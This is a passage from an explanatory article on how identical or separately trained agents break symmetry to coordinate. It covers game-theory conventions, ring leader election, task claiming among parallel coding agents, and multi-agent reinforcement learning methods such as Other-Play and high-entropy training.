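| Robot 1 follows "1 left, 2 right" | both charge | both go left |
| Robot 1 follows "1 right, 2 left" | both go right | both charge |

Numbering the agents turns an anti-coordination game into a matching game, in which they need to pick the same rule. Copies do this automatically, but strangers may not. In a simulation by Qi and colleagues, two cars met in a narrow corridor where one had to pull into a side path. They succeeded in all 100 runs when they had the same plan for who would pull over, and failed in all 100 runs when they had opposite plans.

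Copies also need a shared way of telling the bays apart. If the robots stand face to face, robot 1's left is robot 2's right, so "robot 1 goes to its left and robot 2 to its right" sends both to the same bay. They would do better here to ignore their numbers and both go to their own left. If nothing distinguishes the bays, the robots can still use their numbers to take turns. Robot 1 goes to either bay, and robot 2 watches and takes the other. This takes longer, and the robots still need to agree that robot 1 moves first.

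### Electing a leader by number

Processors connected in a ring can reliably elect a leader if each has a different number, which they can't do without labels. In a method that Ernest Chang and Rosemary Roberts published in 1979, each processor sends its number clockwise, passes on any higher number it receives, and discards any lower one. The processor that receives its own number back becomes the leader, because only the highest number can get past every other processor.

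Suppose four processors have the numbers 3, 7, 2 and 5, in clockwise order, and all start at once.

| Step | Numbers sent | On arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 7, 2 and 5 | processor 7 discards the 3, processor 5 discards the 2 |
| 2 | 7 and 5 | processor 7 discards the 5 |
| 3 | 7 | processor 3 passes it on |
| 4 | 7 | processor 7 gets its own number back |

The election takes eight messages, and announcing the result around the ring takes four more. No processor needs the total number of processors as input.

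The method fails if two processors have the same number. In a ring numbered 7, 3, 7 and 5, each processor with a 7 receives the other's 7 after two steps and treats it as its own, so both become leaders. Manufacturers may intend every number to be unique, but duplicates can still occur, as they did in the encryption keys that some devices generated.

If all the agents know all the numbers, they can also divide up many jobs. The agent with the lowest number takes the first job, the next lowest takes the second, and so on. Ten agents can then cover ten jobs every time, which independent random choices achieve only 0.04% of the time. But the agents must all use the same list of numbers. Suppose agent 3 of five breaks down, and agent 5 knows this while agent 4 doesn't. Agent 5 moves to the fourth job, which agent 4 is still doing, and nobody does the third.

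### Who was there first

Agents can also use their positions as labels. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analysed how animals might settle disputes this way. In their model, often called the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for something worth V. Each can escalate, which means fighting until one retreats or is injured, or display, which means retreating if the other escalates. If both escalate, each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs D. If both display, each has an even chance of winning without a fight. With V = 2 and D = 10, an animal's average payoffs are:

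| | Other escalates | Other displays |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | −4 | 2 |
| Display | 0 | 1 |

Maynard Smith and Parker look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once the whole population follows it. If nothing distinguishes the two animals, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability V/D, or 1/5 here, which earns 0.8 on average.

Now suppose one animal always arrives first, and both know which one it was. They can follow the rule "escalate as the owner, retreat as the newcomer". An animal that is equally often in each position then earns 1 on average and never fights. A rare animal with a different strategy does worse:

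| Strategy in a population where owners keep | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| owner keeps | 1 |
| always display | 0.5 |
| escalate one time in five | 0.2 |
| always escalate | −1 |
| newcomer takes | −1.5 |

The last strategy does worst because the animal fights as a newcomer and gives up ground as an owner. But in a population where every animal does this, the strategy also earns 1 and is just as stable. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, point out that "owner" and "intruder" are arbitrary labels. The animals could just as well follow the rule that whoever is facing the sun gives way.

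Maynard Smith and Parker describe two experiments that seem to show animals using the owner-keeps rule. Hans Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, he left the pair alone. Kummer later repeated this with another female and the males' roles reversed, and again the male who was there first kept the female. So the males weren't simply deferring to the stronger one.

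The other experiment used male swallowtail butterflies, which occupy hilltops. A strange male normally retreats when the occupant challenges him. A researcher named Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, then released both on the same day. Each had been the owner, so the label "owner" no longer distinguished them, and they had a long, damaging fight.

Biologists have argued over whether ownership ever settles contests purely as a convention. According to Kokko and colleagues, owners and intruders usually differ in some other way. For example, a butterfly that holds a sunny spot warms up there and may fight better. They also found that experiments often couldn't separate an animal's willingness to fight from the outcome of the fight. In their model, though, a pure convention can evolve. The model lets the value of a territory and the number of rivals depend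 on how much the population fights. If every animal starts out fighting, the population most likely ends up respecting owners, at least partly. The opposite convention, in which the newcomer takes the territory, is also stable in many of the same conditions, but evolution is less likely to reach it from that starting point.

### When the difference is small

A label doesn't have to be relevant to the dispute, but the agents have to read it the same way. Maynard Smith and Parker give the example of horn size. Two rams that can compare their horns accurately could use the comparison to avoid a fight, even if horn size didn't predict who would win. If they make mistakes, each may think its own horns are larger and fight.

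Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in cars. They gave both cars in the corridor the rule "the car closer to the narrow part goes first", and the cars succeeded in only 76 of 100 runs. One car was usually clearly closer, but they failed when the distances were nearly equal, because noise and delays could then give the two cars different answers about which was closer.

Their remedy is to have the agents magnify a small difference before they act on it. Each robot in the charging-bay example keeps a number z, which they call its opinion, and goes left if z is at least zero when the time comes to choose. Robot 1's opinion changes at the rate

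−3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂)),

and robot 2's follows the same formula with the numbers swapped. The function tanh is close to 3(z₁ − z₂) when the opinions are nearly equal, and levels off at 1 or −1 when they are far apart. If z₁ is slightly above z₂, the formula pushes z₁ up and z₂ down, and at first the gap grows at 15 times its own size per unit of time. The opinions settle near 1 and −1, so the robots go to different bays.

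If the opinions start out exactly equal, however, the tanh term is zero for both, so the opinions stay equal and both robots go to the same bay. The method only magnifies an existing difference. In the corridor simulation, that difference came from initial biases that Qi and colleagues drew independently for each car, and from any differences in the cars' movements. Each car estimated the other car's opinion from that car's motion. The cars succeeded in all 100 runs, and they also did so against cars with fixed plans, because they could take whichever role was left. The guarantee covers only two agents with two options.

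### A traffic light for the game of chicken

The agents can also get their roles from an outside signal. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium to describe this. A source draws a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own action. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if each agent does best by following its advice when the others follow theirs.

Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, uses a version of chicken that can stand for two drivers who approach a crossing from different roads:

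| | Second driver stops | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver stops | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| First driver goes | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a light, the symmetric equilibrium is for each driver to stop with probability 2/3. Each gets 3.33 on average, and they crash one time in nine. With a light, one road gets green and the other gets red, with equal chances. A driver who sees red knows the other is going, so stopping yields 2 and going yields 0. A driver who sees green knows the other is stopping, so going yields 5 and stopping yields 4. Both drivers therefore obey the light, and each gets 3.5 on average.

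They can do better if each driver sees only the lamp for their own road and the light sometimes shows red to both. Suppose "first road green", "second road green" and "both red" are equally likely. A driver who sees red thinks the other is equally likely to stop or go, so stopping is worth (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and going is worth 5/2, which means it is still best to obey.

| Arrangement | Both stop | One goes | Crash | Each driver's average |
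|---|---|---|---|---|
| no light | 44% | 44% | 11% | 3.33 |
| one road always green | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.50 |
| both red a third of the time | 33% | 67% | 0% | 3.67 |
| both red half the time | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.75 |

The last row shows the best result any fair light can achieve with these payoffs. If both lamps were red more than half the time, a driver who saw red would do better to go. Each driver must also see only their own lamp, because a driver who could see that both were red would know the other was stopping, and would go. Copies that can count on acting alike don't need the light here, since they get 4 each by both stopping.

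When the drivers need different roles, a random signal isn't enough by itself. If a single lamp over the crossing showed everyone the same colour, two identical drivers would both go on green. An ordinary traffic light works because it shows different colours to different roads. Each driver's road serves as a label, and the light determines which label gets the better role each time.

### Random messages before acting

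The copies that announced random numbers between one and a million were making their own labels. With m equally likely messages instead of a million, a tie remains with probability 1/m. If the taxis exchange messages once and fall back on coins after a tie, their expected total is

2 − 1/(2m),

which is 1.75 with two messages and 1.95 with ten. Further rounds of messages multiply the chance of a tie by 1/m each time, so three rounds with ten messages work as well as one round with a thousand.

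This is harder when both want the same role. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell 1987) studies firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. They can talk first, but talk is free and not binding. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford 1998) reports that Farrell's players announce their intentions at the same time. The first time one says it will enter and the other says it will stay out, they do what they announced. If that never happens, they play the symmetric equilibrium of the game without talk.

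For the couple choosing between boxing and ballet, with payoffs of 3 and 2, these rules give the following results:

| Rounds of announcements | Chance of agreeing before they act | Each player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.20 |
| 1 | 43% | 1.75 |
| 2 | 58% | 1.96 |
| unlimited | 62% | 2.00 |

A fair and reliable split would give each of them 2.5. More talk doesn't get them to 2.5, because a player with many chances left has little reason to give way now. Farrell concludes that talk can't produce complete coordination if there is even a small conflict.

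That conclusion depends on what the messages mean. Everybody wants to announce the better role, and under the rule "the higher number gets the better role" everybody would send the highest number. Rock, paper, scissors avoids this because each message beats one other and loses to one, so no message has an advantage against a player who chooses at random. If the couple agree that the winner insists and the loser gives way, they tie a third of the time and can then play again. The loser has no reason to break the agreement, since insisting against someone who insists gives a payoff of zero. With enough rounds, their expected payoff gets as close to 2.5 as they like. But they have to share the rule beforehand, as copies do, while Farrell's players have only the literal meaning of their words.

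In an experiment by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), people played a symmetric battle of the sexes in which one or both players could send messages. Messages generally helped, but one-way messages worked best, and two-way messages led to more conflict. This makes sense because the experimenters had already given the players different labels by letting only one of them speak.

### Messages that players only partly understand

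Players who already have names can hold a lottery that never ties. In Blume's example, Pam and Leo play the chicken game above, but first each sends a 1 or a 2 at random. If the sum is even, Pam goes and Leo stops. If it is odd, they do the reverse. Neither player can change these chances alone, because the other's random number makes the sum even half the time. Each gets 3.5 on average, the same as with the ordinary traffic light, and with perfect communication they can't both do better.

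The two players can do better if they sometimes fail to understand each other. Suppose Pam is a physician who sends one of two medical terms, and Leo is a lawyer who sends one of two legal terms. Each understands the other's terms with probability 2/3, and neither knows whether the other has understood. Each player follows the lottery if they understand the other's term and stops otherwise.

They can't crash, because the lottery tells only one of them to go, and anyone who hasn't understood stops. A third of the time both stop, a third of the time only Pam goes, and a third of the time only Leo goes. These are the same odds as for the light with three equally likely settings, so each player gets 3.67 on average. Like the private lamps, the confusion leaves a player who stops unsure whether the other is going.

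The chance of understanding has to be at least 2/3. At 2/3, a player who hasn't understood is indifferent between stopping and going. If it were lower, the other player would stop more often and going would be the better choice. Blume proves that language games of this kind can produce every correlated equilibrium of chicken. These games improve on a lottery between players who already know which of them is Pam and which is Leo, so they don't help copies that have no names.

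### Claiming tasks through a shared file

Programmers who run many copies of a language model on one project often use timing to assign the labels. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. They produced about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks in early 2026. None of the copies was in charge of the others.

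Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and sent its changes to a central copy through git, a system for combining changes to shared files. To claim a task, an agent created a text file named after the task in a folder called "current_tasks", and it deleted the file when it finished. The central copy accepted one change at a time, so if two agents claimed the same task at almost the same time, one agent's file got in first. Git rejected the other agent's change because it was based on an outdated version. That agent then had to fetch the latest version, where it found the first agent's file and picked another task.

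The order of arrival may depend on a few milliseconds of network delay, but the central copy records that order, and all the agents can read it.

An agent must check whether a task is free and claim it in a single step. Otherwise, two agents acting at the same time could both find no file and start work on the same task. Programmers call a step that nothing can interrupt "atomic", and according to course slides from UT Austin, any atomic claim would work. In the slides' own version, each agent tries to create a folder, which fails if the folder already exists. In their simplified account of Carlini's method, the agent also writes its name in the file. Without the names, the two files could be identical, and git can merge identical files without reporting a conflict, which could leave both agents thinking the task was theirs.

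Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a similar system, then experimental and off by default, in the company's coding tool. Agents claim tasks from a shared list, and file locks prevent two agents from claiming the same task at once. The agents also have explicit labels. The session that starts the team is the lead and can assign tasks, and a file that all the agents can read lists each agent's name and identifier.

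Locks help only if there are separate tasks to claim. Carlini's agents divided the work easily while hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, but compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again with independent randomness. A new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC, a compiler known to work, so different agents ran into different bugs. For quick tests, Carlini also gave each agent its own fixed random sample of the test suite, so that agents covered different tests but each could tell when it had broken something.

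At Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, agents of equal status also claimed tasks through a shared file with a lock. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

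Cursor eventually assigned roles instead. Planners created tasks, and workers carried them out without coordinating with one another. Lin says this solved most of the coordination problems and let hundreds of workers run at once. Carlini had also given some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Labels like these, or "Leader" and "Follower" in a prompt, set each agent's role before it starts.

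## Training one policy for every role: shared networks and Other-Play

In most of the examples so far, a person wrote the agents' rule. Agents can also learn a rule through reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and training raises the probability of those that earn rewards. The learned rule is called a policy, and it gives a probability for each action based on what the agent has observed. Developers often train a single network and use it for every agent on a team. This requires fewer parameters and lets the network learn from every agent's experience, but it also makes the agents copies of one another.

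### What a shared network can't learn

If two agents share a network and observe the same thing, they get the same action probabilities, however long the training lasts. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows how this limits the team's reward in a game called XOR. The team earns 1 if its two agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. As with the taxis, a shared network can do no better than toss a fair coin for each agent, which earns 0.5 on average.

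They also prove that two separate networks can learn to earn the full 1. Separate networks start with different random parameters. If one leans slightly towards the first action, the other does better by leaning towards the second, and training widens the gap until one always takes the first action and the other always takes the second. Who does what still depends on chance, but only once, before training, rather than every time the agents act.

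Fu and colleagues measured the loss in a longer game called Bridge. Two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time, and each has to reach the other's starting point. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal, so the best plan is for one to wait beside the bridge while the other crosses.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
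| one shared network | −0.64 |
| one shared network that also receives the agent's number | −0.48 |
| two separate networks | −0.48 |
| best possible | −0.48 |

The loss is moderate, probably because agents that block each other can randomize again. Two versions of value decomposition, another common method, did worse, at −1.18 and −1.48. This method scores each agent's actions separately and assumes that the team's best combination consists of each agent's own best action. In XOR, it therefore can't rate both good outcomes, "1, 2" and "2, 1", as best without rating the two bad ones just as highly. Separate networks don't help, because the error is in how the method combines the scores.

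### Adding the agent's number

The number in the second row of the table is a label that works like the numbers on the taxis' roofs. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single network can act as well as separate networks if its input identifies the agent it is controlling.

Fu and colleagues tested this in ten combat scenarios in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit. Adding the number raised the win rate in nine scenarios, usually by about ten percentage points or less. Units stand in different places and see different things, so a shared network can often give them different roles without a number. But in one scenario the number raised the win rate from 35% to 89%, while separate networks won only 44% of the time. Separate networks generally did badly in large teams, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the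 size of the model.

A shared network may fail to learn every role even if it could play them all. In a simple task from *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), agents of different colours each had to reach a particular landmark. A shared network that received the agents' numbers did much worse once there were three colours, and a larger network didn't solve the problem. According to the paper, what the network learns for one agent interferes with what it learns for the others.

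The taxis' problem can also arise during training. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a game with a reward of 0 if both agents choose 0, 2 if they choose differently and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose both currently choose 0. Each would gain by switching alone, so a method that updates both at once can switch both to 1, which lowers the reward to −1. The paper's remedy is to update one agent first and let the other adapt to the change.

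Agents can also choose their actions one at a time. Fu and colleagues trained a policy in which each agent sees the choices of those before it. With four agents and four actions, the policy learned all 24 ways of giving each agent a different action, while separate networks settled on one. But this method needs an order, and Patil and colleagues point out that identical agents need random bits to agree on one, so they still have to break the symmetry between them.

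### Why self-play fails with strangers

Agent numbers are enough for a team that trains together, but agents that trained separately may have learned opposite rules for using them.

In self-play, an agent trains with itself or with a fixed partner. The pair can settle on any arbitrary convention that works, and nothing in training shows whether other agents would follow it. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) set out to train agents that can cooperate with partners on first meeting. They call this zero-shot coordination, and one of their examples is self-driving cars from several manufacturers. The designers may agree on a training method, but not on the policies it produces. To test a method, researchers train several agents separately and compare how well they play with their training partners (self-play) and with agents from other training runs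 (cross-play).

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they earn its value; otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and one is worth 0.9. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 every time. Two separate runs settle on the same lever only one time in nine, so players from different runs average 0.11 in cross-play. Two strangers should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can identify without names.

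Choosing the 0.9 lever requires some confidence in the partner. With a partner who picks any of the ten levers at random, it earns an average of 0.09, while each of the others earns 0.1. With self-play agents, it earns nothing because they never pull it. It becomes the best choice if the partner pulls it more than about 11% of the time, as a partner who has reasoned the same way will.

### How Other-Play works

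Other-Play changes the training so that arbitrary conventions stop paying. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' policies and J their average total reward. Let Φ be the set of the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of renaming states, observations and actions that leave the game unchanged. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the policies with the highest

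E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a renaming drawn at random from Φ, φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after that renaming, and E means the average over all the draws.

In the lever game, the renamings shuffle the nine levers that pay 1. A pair that plans to pull the third lever scores 1/9 on average, because the partner's "third lever" could be any of the nine. No renaming moves the 0.9 lever, so a plan to pull it scores 0.9. In 30 training runs, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents chose that lever with both their training partners and agents they had not trained with.

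In Other-Play, the trainer gives each agent its own random renaming at the start of every game and then trains as usual. Hu and colleagues argue that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

### Results in Hanabi

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and have to play the cards of each colour in order. They have a limited number of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The highest score is 25, and the game ends early if the players make three mistakes. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play renames them at random in one of 120 ways.

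Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs. "Extra task" means the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards they could play.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and greatly improved cross-play scores. The extra task alone improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did, because it encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about their cards. Self-play agents failed with partners from other runs because their conventions conflicted. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner understood it as "play your second card".

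The agents also played with 20 members of a board game club. People averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. When different people played the same deck with the two agents, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in 3. This small test suggests that people don't share the self-play agents' conventions either.

Random renaming doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and renaming the colours doesn't disrupt this because every colour hint means the same thing.

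### Whether the players can be renamed too

The symmetries in Hu and colleagues' paper cover states, observations and actions, but not players. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points this out and extends the definition so that a symmetry can also swap players.

A symmetry can swap agents and directions at the same time. In an example from Wang and Lawry, two agents have mirrored roles. One turns right when it sees an obstacle on its left, and the other turns left when it sees one on its right. The rules differ, but swapping the agents along with left and right turns each rule into the other.

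Other-Play's effect in the taxi game depends on which names it changes. If it renames only the groups, as in the original definition, the renaming reverses Mobile's choice half the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Whatever the taxis had planned, they split up in one of these cases and not in the other, so every policy scores (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. When the groups are large and the taxis need to match, every policy scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

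Now suppose it renames only the taxis. Each taxi then gets Auto's policy or Mobile's at random, so both taxis choose with the same probabilities, as copies do. The best possible scores are therefore the same as the copies', 1.5 in the original game and 1 with large groups.

| What Other-Play renames | Original taxi game | Large groups |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (self-play) | 2, by splitting up | 1, by matching |
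| the groups | 1.5 for every policy | 0.5 for every policy |
| the taxis | 1.5 at best | 1 at best |
| both | 1.5 for every policy | 0.5 for every policy |

Neither paper renames only the players, but doing so suits copies that share names for the groups. If the agents are strangers who don't share those names, renaming the groups is suitable.

Once the groups have lost their names, adding players to the symmetries changes nothing in a single round, but it matters on the second day. If both taxis went to the same group on the first day, the original version of Other-Play can learn "taxi 1 stays and taxi 2 moves", because the taxis still have numbers. The expected total for two days is then 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. If the taxis are interchangeable too, they have to toss coins again after a failure, and the total is 3.25. The original version therefore implicitly assumes that the players know which of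 them is which. If both taxis ran the policy for taxi 1, they would meet at the same group again. This isn't a problem in Hanabi, where players take turns and the order of play distinguishes them.

### When several policies are equally good

Hu and colleagues proved that Other-Play was the best method, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that their proof assumed that only one policy gets the highest Other-Play score. To study what happens otherwise, they defined the label-free coordination problem:

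1. Each designer receives the same game with randomly changed names.
2. All of them use the same learning method to train a full team of agents.
3. Each designer keeps one agent from their team.
4. These agents play the original game together, with their policies translated back into its names.

The best learning method is the one with the highest average reward in the last step. Because each player's actions can be renamed separately, a two-action matching game and the corresponding anti-coordination game count as the same game here.

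Their counterexample is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. Like Crawford and Haller's attainable strategies, the best Other-Play policies randomize until the players first pull the same lever. The players then face Bhaskar's choice between repeating and switching. If both follow the same rule, they earn 0 on average in the first round and 0.5 in the second. If one repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5 in the second round. In the experiments, Other-Play learned the two rules about equally often, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

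Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may also explain why plain Other-Play scored over eight points lower in Hanabi cross-play than in self-play.

Treutlein and colleagues fix this by adding a tie-breaking function that ranks all the policies with the highest Other-Play score. For example, it could prefer policies whose second action resembles the first, which selects "repeat". The function they tested is more arbitrary. They trained up to 32 policies and recorded how each one played. They replaced the names in these records with numbers in order of first appearance, so the original names couldn't matter. Then they used a neural network with fixed random parameters to turn each record into a number, and kept the policy with the highest average. With this function, agents from different runs came close to the best possible score. They also prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking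 function is an optimal solution to the label-free problem.

They don't consider it a good solution to the original problem, however. All the designers need the same random network, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid that kind of arbitrary agreement. If the designers can share a random network, they could often share a policy.

In a second example, the problem lies in the Other-Play score itself. This is another lever game, but one player has an extra task in a third round, so the two players are no longer interchangeable. After a failed first round, the highest-scoring policies have one particular player switch levers. This guarantees success if both designers choose the same player, but if they choose different players, the second round always fails too. Tossing coins again would be safer, but it scores lower, so Other-Play never learns it and no tie-breaking function can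 select it.

Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers should be able to share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the distinction between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Most cross-play tests are less strict, since they pair agents that trained with the same code and differ only in their random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well these methods work when implementation details differ.

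### Building the symmetry into the network

Other-Play only encourages a network to treat interchangeable things alike. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, guarantee this by changing the network. Their method renames the colours in the input, runs the network, restores the original names in its output, and averages the results over a set of renamings. The averaged network is equivariant, meaning that swapping colours in its input swaps the same colours in its output.

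Averaging over all 120 renamings in Hanabi would be slow, so they used sets of 5 or 10. The method also works on agents that have already finished training. With 10 renamings, the cross-play scores were:

| Agents | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| self-play (the agents of Hu and colleagues) | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
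| Off-Belief Learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

Independent Q-learning trains each agent separately to predict the value of its actions. Off-Belief Learning discourages agents from reading hidden meanings into each other's moves. The Other-Play agents had trained with all 120 renamings and still improved, so they hadn't fully learned the symmetry. But the improvement is small, and an equivariant policy can still be bad. Choosing at random is equivariant, and averaging a policy that acts very differently under each renaming produces something close to random choice.

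In the taxi example, if a network always goes home, averaging it over the two names for the groups produces a fair coin flip. For two copies, this raises the expected total from 1 to 1.5 if they need to split up, but lowers it from 1 to 0.5 if they need to match.

### Training with more randomness

Both methods need a list of the game's symmetries. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler approach that doesn't. Many training methods add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. This approach makes the bonus much larger than usual.

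They use a one-round game in which both players receive the payoff shown:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| First player: B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| First player: C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play learns either "both A" or "both B", each of which earns 2. Agents that learned different conventions get −2 together, so the average over many pairs is 0. If all agents learn "both C" instead, every pair earns 1. When the entropy bonus has a low weight, training ends at A or B depending on where it starts. Above a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, every run ends at the same policy, whose most likely action is C.

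Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of this kind has such a threshold. Above it, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy is equivariant under all the game's symmetries. The theorem covers an idealized form of training that follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered training with noisy estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof.

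A policy trained this way still acts rather randomly, so they finish by having each agent always take its most likely action. In Hanabi, an ordinary training method gave these scores:

| Players | Self-play, low bonus | Cross-play, low bonus | Self-play, high bonus | Cross-play, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
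| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The previous best two-player cross-play score was 24.30, from methods designed for cross-play. Such high scores make it unlikely that Hanabi itself forces separately trained agents into incompatible conventions. They aren't directly comparable with the 15.32 for Other-Play, because Hu and colleagues also varied the network design between agents, while these agents differed only in their random seeds.

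More randomness in training doesn't always lead to the best policy. In another example, Alice knows whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal "on" or "off", which has no agreed meaning, or show Bob the pet, which deducts 3 points. Either player can instead take a safe 1 point. Training with a high bonus for randomness finds the best plan for playing with strangers, which is to show the pet and earn 7. If showing the pet deducts 8, that plan would still earn 2, but training ends with Alice taking the safe 1. The bonus makes Bob guess partly at random, so during training Alice earns less on average by showing the pet than by taking the safe point. In Yokai, another cooperative game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

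The last step, always taking the most likely action, can also go wrong when agents have to split up. In the taxi game, moving the two taxis' probabilities a small distance x away from one half in opposite directions raises the expected total by 2x² but lowers the entropy bonus by about 4wx², where w is the bonus's weight. Above a weight of 0.5, training therefore ends with each taxi choosing as if by a fair coin flip, which is the best that copies can do in one round. But a trained network will rarely give both actions exactly the same probability. If the taxis share a network that gives going home a probability of 0.501, always taking the most likely action sends both of them home every day, so agents in such a task have to keep choosing at random.

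### Watching where the partner looks

The methods so far remove arbitrary conventions, but agents sometimes have to choose among equally good options. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a game to isolate this problem. Two agents have seven steps to consider five cards, then each secretly picks one, and they succeed if they pick the same card. Each agent sees the cards in different colours and in a different order, so they can't coordinate on "red" or "the leftmost card". Agents trained with self-play always succeed with their training partner, but with strangers they succeed only at the chance rate of one in five. Agents trained with Other-Play succeed at the chance rate with both.

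A method called MATE adds a signal to Other-Play. The agents' networks contain an attention map, which shows how strongly the network is using each part of the image. At every step, each agent receives its partner's map from the step before. Training also rewards an agent for attending to the objects its partner is about to focus on. The agents gradually focus on the same card, and then both pick it. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% of the time with agents they had not trained with.

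All three parts were necessary. Without Other-Play's renaming, agents went back to private conventions, scoring perfectly in self-play but only at chance in cross-play. Without the partner's map, or without the training signal that ties attention to objects, they matched no more often than chance.

As in repeated play, players can use the early choices they see to tell the cards apart. Players who could see each other point at cards and used loop avoidance would match within three steps, so MATE's 82% after seven steps leaves room for improvement.

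MATE's advantage was smaller in OvercookedV2, a more complex cooking game. It scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 125 for a high entropy bonus and 117 for Other-Play. The entropy bonus score has an uncertainty of about 14 points, so its comparison with MATE is inconclusive. In a foraging game where the two agents must collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.45 in cross-play and ordinary self-play training scored 0.23. MATE needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and Benintendi and colleagues haven't tested it with people.

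All these tasks reward agents for agreeing on a target. Benintendi and colleagues suggest training agents to divide up work by avoiding what their partner is attending to. Two identical taxis would still need labels or independent randomness, because otherwise both would keep turning away from the same group at the same time.

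## Language-model copies in a single round

Two instances of one language model are copies that can read the rules of a game and reason about each other. Sinishaw and colleagues tested how well such copies do in single-round games without communicating. Thirteen models each played against independent instances of themselves, which knew nothing about the other players except that they were running the same model. Eleven were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, are commercial models that run on their providers' servers.

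The two-player games had between two and ten actions and came in seven scored kinds. Four were matching, anti-coordination, chicken and battle of the sexes. The other three were:

- stag hunt, where cooperating together pays most but a safe action guarantees something
- the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate
- public goods games, where a contribution benefits both players but costs the contributor more than it returns

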